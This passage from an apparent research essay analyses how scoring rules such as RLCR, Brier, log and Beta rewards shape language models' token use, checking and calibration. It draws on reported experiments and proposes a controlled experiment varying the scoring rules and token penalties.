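The theory also assumes a forecaster who weighs the benefit of more evidence against the effort of gathering it. Reinforcement learning compares only the responses that the model samples. If no sampled response to a question contains a useful check, the reward for checking has no effect, however large it is. Stated confidence already shows this problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that calibration training mostly moved probability among a few common values. Training to reward effort could likewise mostly move probability among a few habitual response lengths.

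Noise makes the benefit of effort hard to detect. Under RLCR, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the average reward, but the rewards of individual responses have a standard deviation of about 0.59. Under a correctness reward, the gain is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.35. The ratio of gain to standard deviation is nearly the same, at 0.29 for RLCR and 0.28 for the correctness reward. RLCR therefore makes useful effort more valuable relative to a per-token penalty, but hardly any easier to detect during training.

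Simple learning algorithms can come close to the best policy when the price is explicit and the set of choices is small. Sreenivas and Larson had an algorithm choose between two language models, with 21 possible token budgets for each. After 2,000 rounds of 16 questions, the payment at which it switched to the more expensive model was usually within 10 to 15% of the theoretical value. They had given the algorithm input features that matched the form of the theoretical solution, but a version without those features learned a similar pattern in more rounds.

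Prompted language models did worse in the same role. Three models with 31 to 70 billion parameters saw the prices and the results of the last 20 rounds. They broadly learned when to use the more expensive model, but all of them chose token budgets below the optimum. Sun and colleagues also let models choose an effort level from a task description, and found no consistent advantage over choosing at random. A better method was to start at low effort and retry at the highest effort only if the attempt failed an external check. This matched or improved on the success rate of constant high effort for all eight models, with median savings of 25.3% on competition mathematics and 41.5% on graduate-level science questions. Where no external check exists, well-calibrated confidence could serve instead, which would be a practical reason to train models for calibration.

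### Output length under five scoring rules

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on news forecasts with five proper rules, changing only the scoring rule, and recorded the average number of tokens per forecast. They also estimated how much of the original model's Brier penalty each trained model removed by using more relevant information, rather than by reducing bias or random variation. The last column below gives each rule's curvature weight at 0.285, the share of test questions that resolved "yes". This weight indicates how much the rule rewards a forecaster who knows only that base rate for obtaining a little evidence.

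| Training reward | Tokens per forecast | Information gain | Curvature weight at 0.285 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 363 | 2.2% | 2.2 |
| Log | 454 | 1.3% | 4.9 |
| None (original model) | 663 | – | – |
| Beta(2,8) | 790 | 1.9% | 2.0 |
| Brier | 1,089 | 3.7% | 2.0 |
| Beta(8,8) | 2,692 | 3.7% | 0.8 |

Responses did not get longer as the incentive got stronger. The log score gives the strongest incentive and Beta(8,8) the weakest, but the order of response lengths is almost the reverse. Measuring the incentive by the value of complete knowledge instead of a little evidence doesn't explain this order either, because learning the outcome for certain is worth about 0.60 under the log score, 0.20 under the Brier score and 0.14 under Beta(8,8).

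This does not refute the theory, because training did not penalize token use. But it suggests that something other than the value of information determined the length. Chance is one possibility, since the main comparison used one training run per rule. Turtel and colleagues later repeated the log and Brier conditions with three runs each but did not report token counts for them.

More tokens did not reliably bring more information either. The two models with the longest outputs had the largest information gains, but the Beta(8,8) model used about two and a half times as many tokens as the Brier model for the same gain. The spherical model had a larger gain than the log model with fewer tokens. In the repeated runs, the Brier models again had a larger information gain than the log models, but both averaged an AUROC of 0.7395. The Brier models' advantage in information gain therefore depends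 partly on the statistical model used for the decomposition.

The same experiment also tested whether sampling several forecasts per question helps. Taking the median of five forecasts from the log model used five times the computation, about 2,270 tokens per question, and lowered the average squared error only slightly, from 0.1653 to 0.1627. It was still better than a single forecast from the Beta(8,8) model, which used 2,692 tokens and had an error of 0.1731. For the original model, the median lowered the error from 0.1861 to 0.1788, so resampling helped more before training than after it.

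### RLCR's extra tokens

RLCR models write much longer responses than correctness-trained ones, and most of the extra text is checking. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained models with and without the written analysis of uncertainty:

| Model | Tokens, HotpotQA | Squared error, HotpotQA | Tokens, other subjects | Squared error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 249 | 0.21 | 300 | 0.21 |
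| RLCR, no analysis | 113 | 0.23 | 179 | 0.26 |
| Correctness reward, with analysis | 224 | 0.35 | 221 | 0.41 |
| Correctness reward | 92 | 0.37 | 142 | 0.46 |

For the RLCR model, the analysis changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so it would add almost nothing to a correctness reward, as the derivation from V predicts. Under RLCR, it adds about 0.02 to the average reward on HotpotQA for 136 tokens, and nearly 0.05 on other subjects for 121 tokens. It would therefore be worthwhile if the reward were reduced by no more than roughly 0.0002 per token on HotpotQA and 0.0004 on the other subjects. These figures are rough because the published errors have only two decimal places.

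The experiment doesn't show that the scoring rule caused the checking, because the prompt asked for an analysis and a separate reward required one in the right format. But the format reward didn't set a length, and responses gradually grew longer during RLCR training. Standard GRPO can lengthen wrong answers because it averages each response's update over its tokens, which weakens the penalty per token in a long response. Damani and colleagues avoided that bias by averaging over all the tokens in a batch. The growth may therefore reflect a real incentive to check, but the study had no control trained to write an analysis without a reward for calibration, since the correctness-trained model wrote its analysis only when tested.

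After training, analyzing the same answer repeatedly added little. The model's stated confidence varied more when it solved the question again, which suggests that a new solution provides more new evidence than reanalyzing an old one. Across seven datasets, accuracy rose with the number of solutions. Weighting each solution's vote by the model's confidence in it beat an ordinary majority vote, choosing the single most confident response, and weighting votes by the probability of the generated text. Calibrated confidence therefore made the extra solutions more useful.

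### Whether longer reasoning improves calibration

More evidence can't lower a forecaster's expected score under a proper rule if the forecaster interprets it correctly. Studies of language models not trained with scoring rules have had mixed results.

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, sometimes even when they were less accurate. GLM-Z1, for instance, got 57% of one set of factual questions right, compared with 64% for its counterpart, but had a lower ECE (0.209 versus 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 versus 0.643). When the researchers interrupted the reasoning at various points, calibration was generally better the later they stopped it.

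They then edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on TriviaQA. Removing the part that discussed confidence raised the ECE only from 0.042 to 0.063. Removing the alternatives and changes of direction from the rest of the reasoning raised it to 0.161, while accuracy stayed the same. Much of the useful checking therefore happens while the model is working out its answer. Making the model continue after it had finished did not reliably help.

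Higher effort settings can make calibration worse. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) varied the effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On graduate-level science questions, high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE grew. On questions answered incorrectly at every effort level, o3-mini became more confident as effort increased, while Claude's overconfidence hardly changed.

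*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found a similar effect when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident experts were in statements about climate science. As the model's thinking budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its overconfidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. Overconfidence was measured against the experts' confidence levels, so the result concerns agreement with experts, not whether each statement was true.

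If a forecaster updates correctly, its confidence in a fixed answer should not rise on average as it reasons, because the possible evidence for and against the answer balances out. A systematic rise means that the model is treating its own repetition as evidence, so further reasoning makes it overconfident. A proper score penalises this overconfidence, but a correctness reward doesn't.

Comparing long and short responses at a single setting is less informative. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer chains were associated with lower accuracy and lower confidence, perhaps only because harder questions lead to longer chains. Chain length had no consistent relationship with calibration error.

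Recent agents also check more at higher effort without necessarily succeeding more often. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort settings, Sun and colleagues counted an average of 6.6 verification steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. Across models and benchmarks, tasks solved at every setting cost up to 42 times as much at the highest setting as at the lowest. The benchmarks scored only success, but the extra checks would have had value if the agents had reported their confidence and someone had used it.

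### A single threshold or a calibrated number

The V-shaped rule needs another change before a trainer can use it when the model chooses its own answers. With a prior of 0.5, it would give a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer reported with a confidence of 0. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a worse answer never earns more than a better one, the slope of V must stay between 0 and 1, and checking can raise the expected reward by at most E[max(r − μ, 0)]. V(p) = max(μ, p) reaches that limit, and corresponds to a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and μ for abstaining.

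The best joint reward for checking is therefore an abstention reward with its threshold at the prior. If evidence moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6, this reward gives a gain of 0.05, while RLCR gives 0.01, or 0.005 after rescaling to the same range. But the abstention reward doesn't distinguish a confidence of 0.51 from one of 0.99, and it gives no incentive to put effort into solving if the success probability would still be below the threshold.

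Damani and colleagues trained a model with such a reward, setting the value of abstaining at 0.5. To measure calibration, they told it not to abstain and asked for its confidence as a number. On HotpotQA, its accuracy matched RLCR's at 62.1%, but its ECE was 0.31 compared with RLCR's 0.03, and its AUROC was 0.61 compared with 0.69. The poor ECE is unsurprising because the reward never depended on the stated confidence. The lower AUROC is stronger evidence against the method because it suggests that training with the abstention reward did not improve the model's checking. But this was not a full test of the economic rule, since the threshold was the same for every question and the reward did not penalize token use.

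Adding a small strictly proper score to the abstention reward would restore only a weak incentive for honesty, which training noise could easily hide. It looks more promising to apply the abstention reward to the analysis and train the probability that follows with a separate, exact scoring-rule loss. Honesty would then not depend on a small part of a noisy reward, but the model would still have little reason to check answers when its confidence is far from the abstention threshold.

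### An experiment that could decide the matter

A useful experiment would vary the scoring rule and the token penalty independently. It could compare a correctness reward, RLCR, the equal-weight reward and an abstention reward with its threshold set to each question's estimated prior. It would test each reward with no token penalty and with two penalty sizes, using GRPO without division by the standard deviation. At least five training runs per condition would help separate the effect of the rule from chance.

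In one half of the experiment, the model would receive a question and a fixed answer, and could write out checks of any length before stating a confidence or abstaining. Because the answer can't change, any value must come from checking. If checking is penalized, the theory predicts that the model will stop checking under the correctness reward but continue under RLCR wherever checking changes the forecast enough. Under the abstention reward, it should mostly check answers whose prior is close to the threshold.

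In the other half, the model would also solve the question. Before training, the researchers would estimate each question's difficulty from a separate set of short responses. Compared with the correctness reward, RLCR should shift tokens from questions with a success probability below 0.5 to easier ones above that threshold. Doubling the correctness part of RLCR should remove the loss of effort on hard questions.

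Token counts alone would not be enough, because a model can write useless text. The researchers should also cut the reasoning short at several points, replace some checks with filler of the same length, and measure how AUROC and the proper score change. If output lengths differ between scoring rules as much without a token penalty as with one, or if filler works as well as real checks, the economic theory does not explain how these models use computation.
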